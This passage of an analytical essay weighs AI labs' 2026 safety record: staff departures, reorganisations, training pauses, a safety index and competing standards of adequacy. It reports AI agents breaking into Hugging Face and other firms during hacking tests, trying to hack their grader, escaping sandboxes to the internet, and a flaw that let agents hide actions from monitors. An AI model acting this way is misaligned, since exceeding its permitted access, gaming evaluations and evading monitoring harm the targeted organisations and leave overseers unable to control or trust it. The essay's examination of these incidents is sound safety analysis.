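| Safety Systems | Its head, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in July 2026, and OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety |

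A company can close a team and continue the team's work elsewhere, so the table does not show that OpenAI did less safety research each time it closed one. But a new team needs time to build expertise, and its leader has to win influence again. One policy researcher who left after AGI Readiness closed told colleagues that she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside.

Safety work is harder to continue when the people who led it leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at OpenAI, left in July. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year. OpenAI was also replacing executives in other departments, so some of these departures may have been ordinary turnover before a share sale.

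#### Moving safety under research

OpenAI's July reorganisation could strengthen or weaken its safety staff. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) presents it as the latest in a long line of safety departures and closed teams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

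Chen's point is reasonable, because a team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except ask for a delay, while people involved from the start can influence how developers train it. Gizmodo notes that Mia Glaese, the new vice president, was also OpenAI's head of alignment. Putting her in charge of research as well as safety may have given someone who understands the problem more authority than Heidecke had.

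But the same executive is now responsible both for making progress and for finding reasons to hold it back. When these conflict, she may settle the conflict herself before it reaches the chief executive or the board. A separate head of safety could at least take an objection to them directly. OpenAI has kept its Safety Advisory Group and a head of preparedness, who deals with severe risks. The best evidence for Chen's claim would be cases in which safety staff changed or delayed a launch under the new arrangement.

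### What is known about Anthropic and Google DeepMind

There are no established public figures for the share of employees or computing power assigned to safety at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so ranking the three labs by these measures is guesswork.

According to Observer, Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as some months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. He gave no percentage, and he counted research, informing the public and arguing for regulation among those efforts.

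Google DeepMind's main team for AGI safety wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent the year before and by 37 per cent so far that year. Those figures imply that the team had nearly doubled, but it did not say how many people it had. The figures are two years old and exclude safety work elsewhere in Google.

Anthropic has given firmer numbers on how many people it reassigned in 2026. By the end of November it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. At that point it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

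A hundred people would be a little over 4 per cent of the staff Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and probably a smaller share by November, since the company had kept hiring. How much difference they make depends on how many people were already doing this work, a number Anthropic has not published. Another 100 would increase a team of 200 by half, but a team of 600 by only about a sixth.

The moves are better evidence of changed priorities than ordinary hiring would be, because they took people away from making Anthropic's models more capable. A company that hires 100 safety researchers and 400 capability researchers can have a bigger safety team while shifting its focus toward capabilities. It is unclear how much the moves slowed development, though, since Claude was by then writing most of the company's code.

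Anthropic has also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and building heavily restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of fixes shows that the staff had plenty to do, but not how many serious problems remain. Amodei said that AI was finding weaknesses on a similar scale across the industry.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

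Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining rather than on a safety team, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they thought they had to get there first. He accepted that Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he objected that no private company should take such a gamble unless it was extraordinarily confident that there was no better way.

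Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports the public reply of Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. He agreed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about what might follow if AI systems began to improve themselves.

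Coxon knew both companies from the inside, but he worked in pretraining and may not have known everything their safety staff were doing. Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence on that point, because judging Anthropic's alignment work is his job and he had every reason to make it sound better. His 10 per cent estimate is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent, and other well-informed people could give very different figures, but he can much more easily know whether the company has a plan.

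Amodei did not dismiss the warning either. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes him as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic's leaders knew about the danger, and better communication between staff and management would not have settled the dispute.

### Who understands the danger, and who decides

One of Yudkowsky's requirements for adequacy is that people who understand the danger control the project. OpenAI did badly on this in 2024. The team it had chosen to solve the safety problem could not get the chips it thought it needed, and the company closed the team within a year of forming it. OpenAI's new structure might work better, but outsiders can't tell yet.

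Anthropic comes closer, because its chief executive, Amodei, has studied the risks of AI since at least 2016 and speaks openly about them. He wrote in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Hubinger had said two months earlier that Anthropic had no plan for the most dangerous systems. Both could be right if somebody finds a plan in time. Yudkowsky, however, wanted authority to rest with people who expect alignment to be extremely hard, and Amodei, who makes the decisions at Anthropic, sounds more confident than Hubinger, who looks for the flaws.

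Even if Hubinger made the decisions, Anthropic would fail this standard as long as it had no plan. Google DeepMind is harder to judge because outsiders know less about how often its safety staff win disagreements with the people who build and sell its models.

By a good-enough standard, a larger safety team is progress if it leads to work that nobody would otherwise have done. The gain is smaller when researchers only change employers. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so Anthropic's safety team grew while OpenAI's shrank. His move was still a gain overall if it gave him more chips and more influence, but counting only one lab's recruits would exaggerate the benefit. Anthropic's reassignments look better by this test, since they moved people from making AI more capable to working on safety.

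#### Do safety staff make a dangerous project respectable?

A respected safety team might do harm by making a lab look responsible. Investors and politicians may worry less about a company that employs well-known safety researchers, and engineers who would hesitate to work on dangerous technology may feel comfortable joining. If so, the team's research has to make up for the extra money and talent that its reputation brings to the rest of the lab.

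Coxon's career partly supports this objection. He joined Anthropic partly because it seemed more careful than OpenAI, and then helped train its models. His move had little effect on the industry because he had been doing the same work for a competitor. The effect would be larger for someone who would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

Amodei argues that a good reputation also improves other companies. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few did so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but he names no practice that spread this way.

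Mowshowitz likes the idea, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he suggests that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. He also thinks that even the best conduct Anthropic is encouraging is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals who copied it would become safer but still not safe enough, and Anthropic's example would also encourage them to race.

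Safety staff should add more to a lab's legitimacy if they are free to tell the public bad news. In 2024 OpenAI was making departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused or broke the terms could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back. He also said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would have it changed. While the provision was in force, outsiders could not take former employees' silence as a sign that all was well.

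Hubinger criticised Anthropic's readiness publicly, under his own name, while he worked there. After that, nobody could reasonably take his presence as a sign that the company had the problem under control. Anthropic may still benefit from looking open enough to employ a critic.

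## Pauses, delays and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed advanced work in 2026. These decisions are the best evidence so far of what a lab does when caution hurts its business. Stopping a training run can leave expensive chips idle and let rivals catch up, so it is a much bigger sacrifice than letting a worried researcher speak in public.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

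In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack the company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. Amodei said the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

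The damage was minimal, but OpenAI now had a clear case of a capable AI pursuing a goal by means its developers never allowed, which the labs had warned about for years.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that it was also slowing the release of new models. The pause was narrower than the headlines suggest. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI had stopped only the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and only for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

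OpenAI started rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a week after that run began. The August pause may have delayed the launch, but it is unclear by how much.

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about going further, with a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing its training, because it can use some of the chips to serve paying customers. Nothing shows that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage makes it harder to estimate how much OpenAI lost by pausing.

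### Eleven days in September

OpenAI began its widest pause alone on 20 September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It also stopped using them internally, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement mentions only internal use, which suggests that customers kept access to the models already on sale.

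Some agents also kept running inside OpenAI, because the company had teams of them try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and some escaped to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity.

Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI decided to keep frontier training off the internet altogether. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can practise browsing. OpenAI says it will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but has not said what those safeguards would be.

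Outsiders could confirm little of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

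OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A rival deciding whether to match the pause could have believed for most of October that it was still in force. Geoffrey Irving foresaw this difficulty with promises to pause if others do, and it arose even though OpenAI had been fairly open about why it stopped.

OpenAI had also set itself a condition that it did not clearly meet before it restarted training. On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework for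 them.

#### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but news broke on 28 September that it was shelving the release. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI gave it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

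In some ways this is better evidence of restraint than the 11-day pause, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product and gave up the sales it would have brought that month. If the researchers who objected were safety staff, this also supports Mark Chen's claim that the July reorganisation would give safety staff more say over launches. OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier and could still sell it.

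### Anthropic's intrusions and its summer pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. It disclosed this on 30 July without naming them. Amodei considers these incidents less severe than OpenAI's, but he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

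In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. The pause was a sensible precaution, because an AI that learns to hack during training may use the skill elsewhere, but it was partial, since Anthropic could still train its models on less dangerous tasks.

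Anthropic had imposed a longer delay before any of these disclosures, holding back the general release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from February to June.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had led to the decision.

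According to Mathur, Anthropic is using the delay to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It is also replacing outside software with its own, improving its pretraining data and practice tasks, and checking whether new training methods would make a model harder to monitor. Amodei has said the delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

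Anthropic announced two other restrictions at the same time. It has held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work from the first day. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment.

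Much other work continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, and updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The delay still allowed research on better training methods and any training that does not count as pretraining.

#### How would anyone know?

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another reply was that somebody inside Anthropic would expose a fake, because the announcement was so public.

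Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, gives a better reason to believe the delay is real. According to the post, Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the company probably did change its schedule. But only Anthropic knew the original date, and it alone will decide when its security is good enough to begin pretraining.

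The same is true of the 14-day wait. Anthropic itself decides whether a given experiment improves safety or capability, and a lot of work does both.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with roughly the access that employees have, might eventually solve this problem. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September. OpenAI made the same promise. Mowshowitz called it an excellent commitment but wrote that it had not been fully carried out in practice. The labs let evaluators in but did not give them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

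### Google DeepMind

Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May, also during a test of its hacking skills. According to KTVU, Google made the disclosure after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported intrusions by their own models.

It is unclear when Google found out, or whether it paused any training or testing as a result. The intrusions look much like Anthropic's, but Anthropic searched its records and published what it found nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The public learned of Google's case four months after the event, and only because a newspaper had asked. An outside regulator would have wanted to know much sooner, particularly because a warning from Google in May might have led the other labs to check their tests before July.

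### The labs' own calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that he had seen from the Hugging Face incident what a badly behaved group of agents might do with more ability. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

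He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

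His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He said pacing did not mean halting training. In the November essay he also proposed a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

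A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want the labs to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise those limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control of its future.

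OpenAI suggests measuring the steps by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

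Perplexity is attractive because a lab can calculate it for any model without first working out which dangerous tasks to test. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. It also does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which have produced much of the recent progress. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can check them.

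The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's plan is more definite. It relies on the law, because he doesn't think people should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the companies.

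### How much time the measures buy

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, a research group, welcomed Amodei's November essay but thought it far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates how long each measure would delay the point when AI fully automates AI research and the point when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

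| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if adopted throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, putting off one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and when pretraining begins in January, it can use whatever the company's people and AIs have worked out since November.

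These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and nobody has been able to test its assumptions about how AI speeds up research. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact values. A rule that applies to each new model delays progress repeatedly, unlike a single late start.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He also prefers limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking dangerous models, because blocking would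 require officials to make disputed judgements about which models are dangerous.

Lifland's figures are awkward for Amodei even if they are several times too low. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two would make a large difference, but the steps Anthropic has taken alone seem likely to provide weeks at best. He could answer that these are first steps and that the law he proposes would do more, but Lifland estimates that the waiting period in that law would provide only months.

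Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but that is an objection to a pause that excludes them. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered, and if not, to defend that view on its own merits.

### The pauses under each standard

An adequacy standard requires a lab to stop when it cannot show that its work is safe, and to restart only when it can. OpenAI did well to stop its most advanced training in September because of one model's limited escape, but it handled the restart badly. It resumed after 11 days, while the framework for its safety cases was unfinished and outside evaluators had yet to confirm some of its repairs. Keeping training offline makes an escape less likely, but agents had just found ways out of environments that OpenAI had built to hold them.

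Anthropic's November decision comes closer to meeting the standard, because the company judged its own safeguards too weak and waited without an accident prompting it. But it has not published the level of safety it wants to reach, and six weeks was too short to produce the plan for aligning superintelligence that Evan Hubinger said in September was missing. The next model may be safe enough to train without such a plan, but Anthropic would have to show that.

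By a good-enough standard, nearly all these decisions were better than carrying on as before. An 11-day stop helps rivals very little, and OpenAI used the time to find and repair real weaknesses. Those repairs mattered more than the delay itself. If each month of delay lowers risk by half a percentage point, the invented figure used earlier, then a delay of two or three days lowers it by about 0.04 of a point, and one of two to four weeks by a quarter to half a point. Better security and moving staff to safety work may easily matter more than the delay.

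How much credit OpenAI deserves for pausing depends on the baseline. The pause made the world safer than it would have been if OpenAI had kept training. Compared with a world in which OpenAI's agents had never attacked anyone, though, it mostly repaired a problem that the company had created. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first is a judgement on the decision to pause.

### Will a lab pay to stop?

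OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Amodei described Anthropic's hold-ups in launching models as "costly delays", as Scripps News reported. Neither company had a promise from its rivals when it stopped. These cases show that two claims about the labs are false if taken literally. Critics often assume that no company would stop if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and Hassabis and Amodei suggested, in the labs' defence, that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

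It is harder to say how much they paid, because neither has published a figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the November announcement, as WPXI reported, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, put the jump in the headline. The rise is poor evidence about the cost of the delay in either direction. If the October prospectus had already disclosed the delay, investors knew about it before the shares began trading. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy Anthropic's shares that day.

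Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos may have been the largest sacrifice, since by Amodei's account it probably lost the company much of its lead. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity but did not have to stop its research, which a halt would end.

The critics' claim still holds in a narrower form, since no lab has stopped all its frontier development for months while its rivals carried on, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents it could hardly ignore. A purely commercial company might also stop for weeks to make repairs, because a second incident could bring lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way. The company says no incident caused it, though it was then facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been its allies.

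The pauses are also a first, weak test of whether rivals follow when one company pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced the pause by then. About a month later, Anthropic told investors about its own delay. OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to decide to delay, or both companies may have been reacting to the same incidents that summer.

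Mowshowitz has promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for a long time and does itself real harm by pausing. A six-week delay to one stage of training does not meet that condition while research continues and new products are on sale. He might have to admit it if Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January and keeps waiting while OpenAI or Google releases something better.

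## Why the two standards reach opposite verdicts

Most of the labs' decisions fail an adequacy standard. Many of them pass a good-enough standard, and the verdict on most of the others depends on something nobody has measured.

| Decision | Adequacy standard | Good-enough standard | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs adopt safety policies, 2023–24 | Fails | Passes, unless the policies drew effort away from legal limits | No |
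| OpenAI enters the race | Fails | Probably fails | Yes |
| Anthropic enters the race | Fails | The best case of the three labs, but unproven | Unclear |
| OpenAI denies its Superalignment team the promised computing power | Fails | Fails, if the team's account is right | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Fails | Depends on how much trust it lost | Unclear |
| The labs automate AI research | Fails | Depends on whether they spend the time saved on safety | Unclear |
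| Anthropic moves staff to safety work | Falls short while it has no plan for superintelligence | Passes | No |
| OpenAI stops training in September 2026 | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| OpenAI restarts after 11 days | Fails | Defensible, because it had repaired real weaknesses | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Comes close | Passes | Partly |

Stopping a system that has just escaped passes both standards, and promising safety researchers computing power and then withholding it fails both. The verdicts differ on measures that help but fall short, which describes much of what the labs have done.

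### A report card with both verdicts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked Anthropic first among nine AI companies, with a C+. It also called the industry's efforts on existential safety, meaning its preparations for AI that could match or surpass people, "entirely inadequate".

The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which all three labs answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, the alignment researcher David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of AI. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well, using fixed standards rather than a curve, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six area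 grades.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** |

The overall grade is an average in which existential safety counts for only a sixth, so a zero there would have lowered Anthropic's score by less than 0.3 of a point and left it in first place with a C+. Yudkowsky's rule that a merged project is only as secure as its weaker half suggests using the lowest grade instead. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

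An average makes sense if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Openness might do this if it lets a government notice a danger in time to stop it. But publishing a model's instructions doesn't make up for not knowing how to control the model.

One expert called Anthropic's plan both "sensible" and "entirely inadequate". The Future of Life Institute then applied the second phrase to the whole industry in its summary. The grades do support that broader judgement, since no company scored above a D+ on existential safety. The three labs outscored the rest in that category mainly because they had published more relevant research and supported outside researchers, and the panel found that none of the three had an explicit strategy.

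Ranking Anthropic first is not quite a verdict under the good-enough standard either, because the experts did not estimate what would happen without Anthropic. One of them also warned that companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If so, a lab could rank first by a wide margin and still do little to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

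#### What the panel said about pausing

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute also examined the labs' more recent statements in favour of a pause, in which each company said it would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, or said what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

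The panel applies the adequacy standard when it asks for red lines at which a company would pause unilaterally. It advised Anthropic to reverse the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to make clear who can halt a model independently of the company's executives.

Russell went further and said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allow, since both still require some safeguards. But he is right that both policies allow a lab to go ahead in conditions the earlier versions would have ruled out.

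#### How far to trust the grades

The grades rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, and the Institute had to assume that the companies' official statements were true. It could not assess how well they protect their model weights from theft, so the grades leave out most of what Yudkowsky calls operational security. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the pauses of August, September and November, which might have raised or lowered several grades.

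The Institute campaigns as well as assesses, and it gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Someone who opposes such a ban would not count endorsing it as a safety practice. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, the French company that came last, complained that the framework does not suit how it develops its models, which users can download and modify. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between the scores, but they hardly affect the finding that nobody has a convincing plan for superintelligence.

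### What one step of extra care is worth

People can accept all this evidence and still disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab raises its care from 3 to 4 on a scale of 10. The improvement makes no difference if survival requires an 8, but it helps if each step adds 3 percentage points to the chance of survival.

Karnofsky's view is close to the gradual curve. He wrote in *Success without dignity* that "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds". Yudkowsky's image of a bridge that stops partway across a river describes the threshold.

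Someone unsure which curve is right should expect something in between:

| Belief that survival requires 8 | Expected gain from raising care from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points |
| 80% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points |
| 0% | 3 points |

The step is worthwhile only if its gain exceeds any harm that comes with it. If the lab pays for its extra care by selling a more powerful model, it may speed up its rivals and leave governments less time to agree on a halt. Suppose this harm amounts to 1 percentage point whichever curve is right. Then the step is worthwhile only to someone who thinks the gradual curve has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

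A person can also believe in a threshold without knowing where it lies. Suppose survival is impossible below the threshold and 90 per cent likely at or above it. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the threshold is 4 rather than 8, raising care from 3 to 4 adds 0.02 × 90, or 1.8 percentage points, to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky's S-shaped curve reflects this kind of uncertainty, so he can call most safety work inadequate and still think it adds dignity.

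The two views also lead to different choices of project. Suppose a lab must choose between the certain step from 3 to 4 and an ambitious plan that has a 10 per cent chance of raising its care to 8 and otherwise achieves nothing. On the gradual curve, the certain step is worth 3 points and the ambitious plan is worth 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 points. If survival requires 8, the ambitious plan is worth 0.1 × 90, or 9 points, and the certain step is worth nothing.

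With even odds on the two curves, the ambitious plan is worth 5.25 points and the certain step is worth 1.5. But if the plan has only a 1 per cent chance of working, its value drops to about half a point and the certain step is better. People who agree about the curves can therefore still disagree about whether to work on a treaty that no government is ready to sign.

There is no single scale for how careful real labs are, and several kinds of care may be necessary at once. A lab that is excellent at testing and poor at security could score 9 for testing and 3 for security.

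### How hard is alignment?

The shape of the curve depends mostly on whether ordinary engineering can find and correct a model's worst faults in time. If it can, each improvement prevents some disasters, but if it can't, small improvements may prevent only the smaller disasters.

The hopeful evidence is that language models pick up a detailed understanding of human values from what people write. In a discussion of *Success without dignity*, one reader argued that people had expected this to be much harder, had overrated the need for brilliant insights, and had underrated ordinary engineering. Another replied that knowing what makes people happy is different from caring about it. A model trained on human writing learns about both kindness and ambition, and developers have to make sure that kindness guides its behavior more than ambition does.

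Today's models can describe good conduct very well, but some have broken into other companies' systems during tests. Those cases show that a model's knowledge of what people want is weak evidence about what it will do, though they do not prove that a stronger model would try to take over.

Members of the Institute's panel also doubted the labs' favourite methods. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings and hope to detect problems, but one expert objected that "detection is not prevention". Detecting a problem is useful only if someone can then stop the model. Another pointed out that some chatbots have harmed people by being too agreeable, so a model can do what its user wants and still be dangerous.

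Better experiments could narrow this disagreement. Researchers can train a hidden fault into a model and ask a separate team to find and remove it. The gradual view would gain support if such teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, and the threshold view would gain support if they suddenly began to fail. Before training a new model, labs could also publish predictions of how it will misbehave, since a developer who understands a system should be able to predict its faults.

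Experiments would not fully settle the matter, because Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only when a model could get away with them, and no safe experiment can recreate that situation exactly. Repeated success would still weaken the case for his forecast, and it would be reckless to ignore the forecast if the experiments kept failing.

### Would a rival replace a lab that stopped?

A good-enough defence of a lab is strongest when the lab's likely replacement is much worse. The leader's score from the Institute would fall by 0.38 points if OpenAI replaced Anthropic, and by 2.01 if xAI did. The scores do not measure the risk of catastrophe, but they suggest that Anthropic's defenders should say which competitor they have in mind.

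The differences show up in the models as well as in the companies' paperwork. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ greatly in how safely they behave when acting on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. This supports the fear that a careful lab's customers might move to a more dangerous model.

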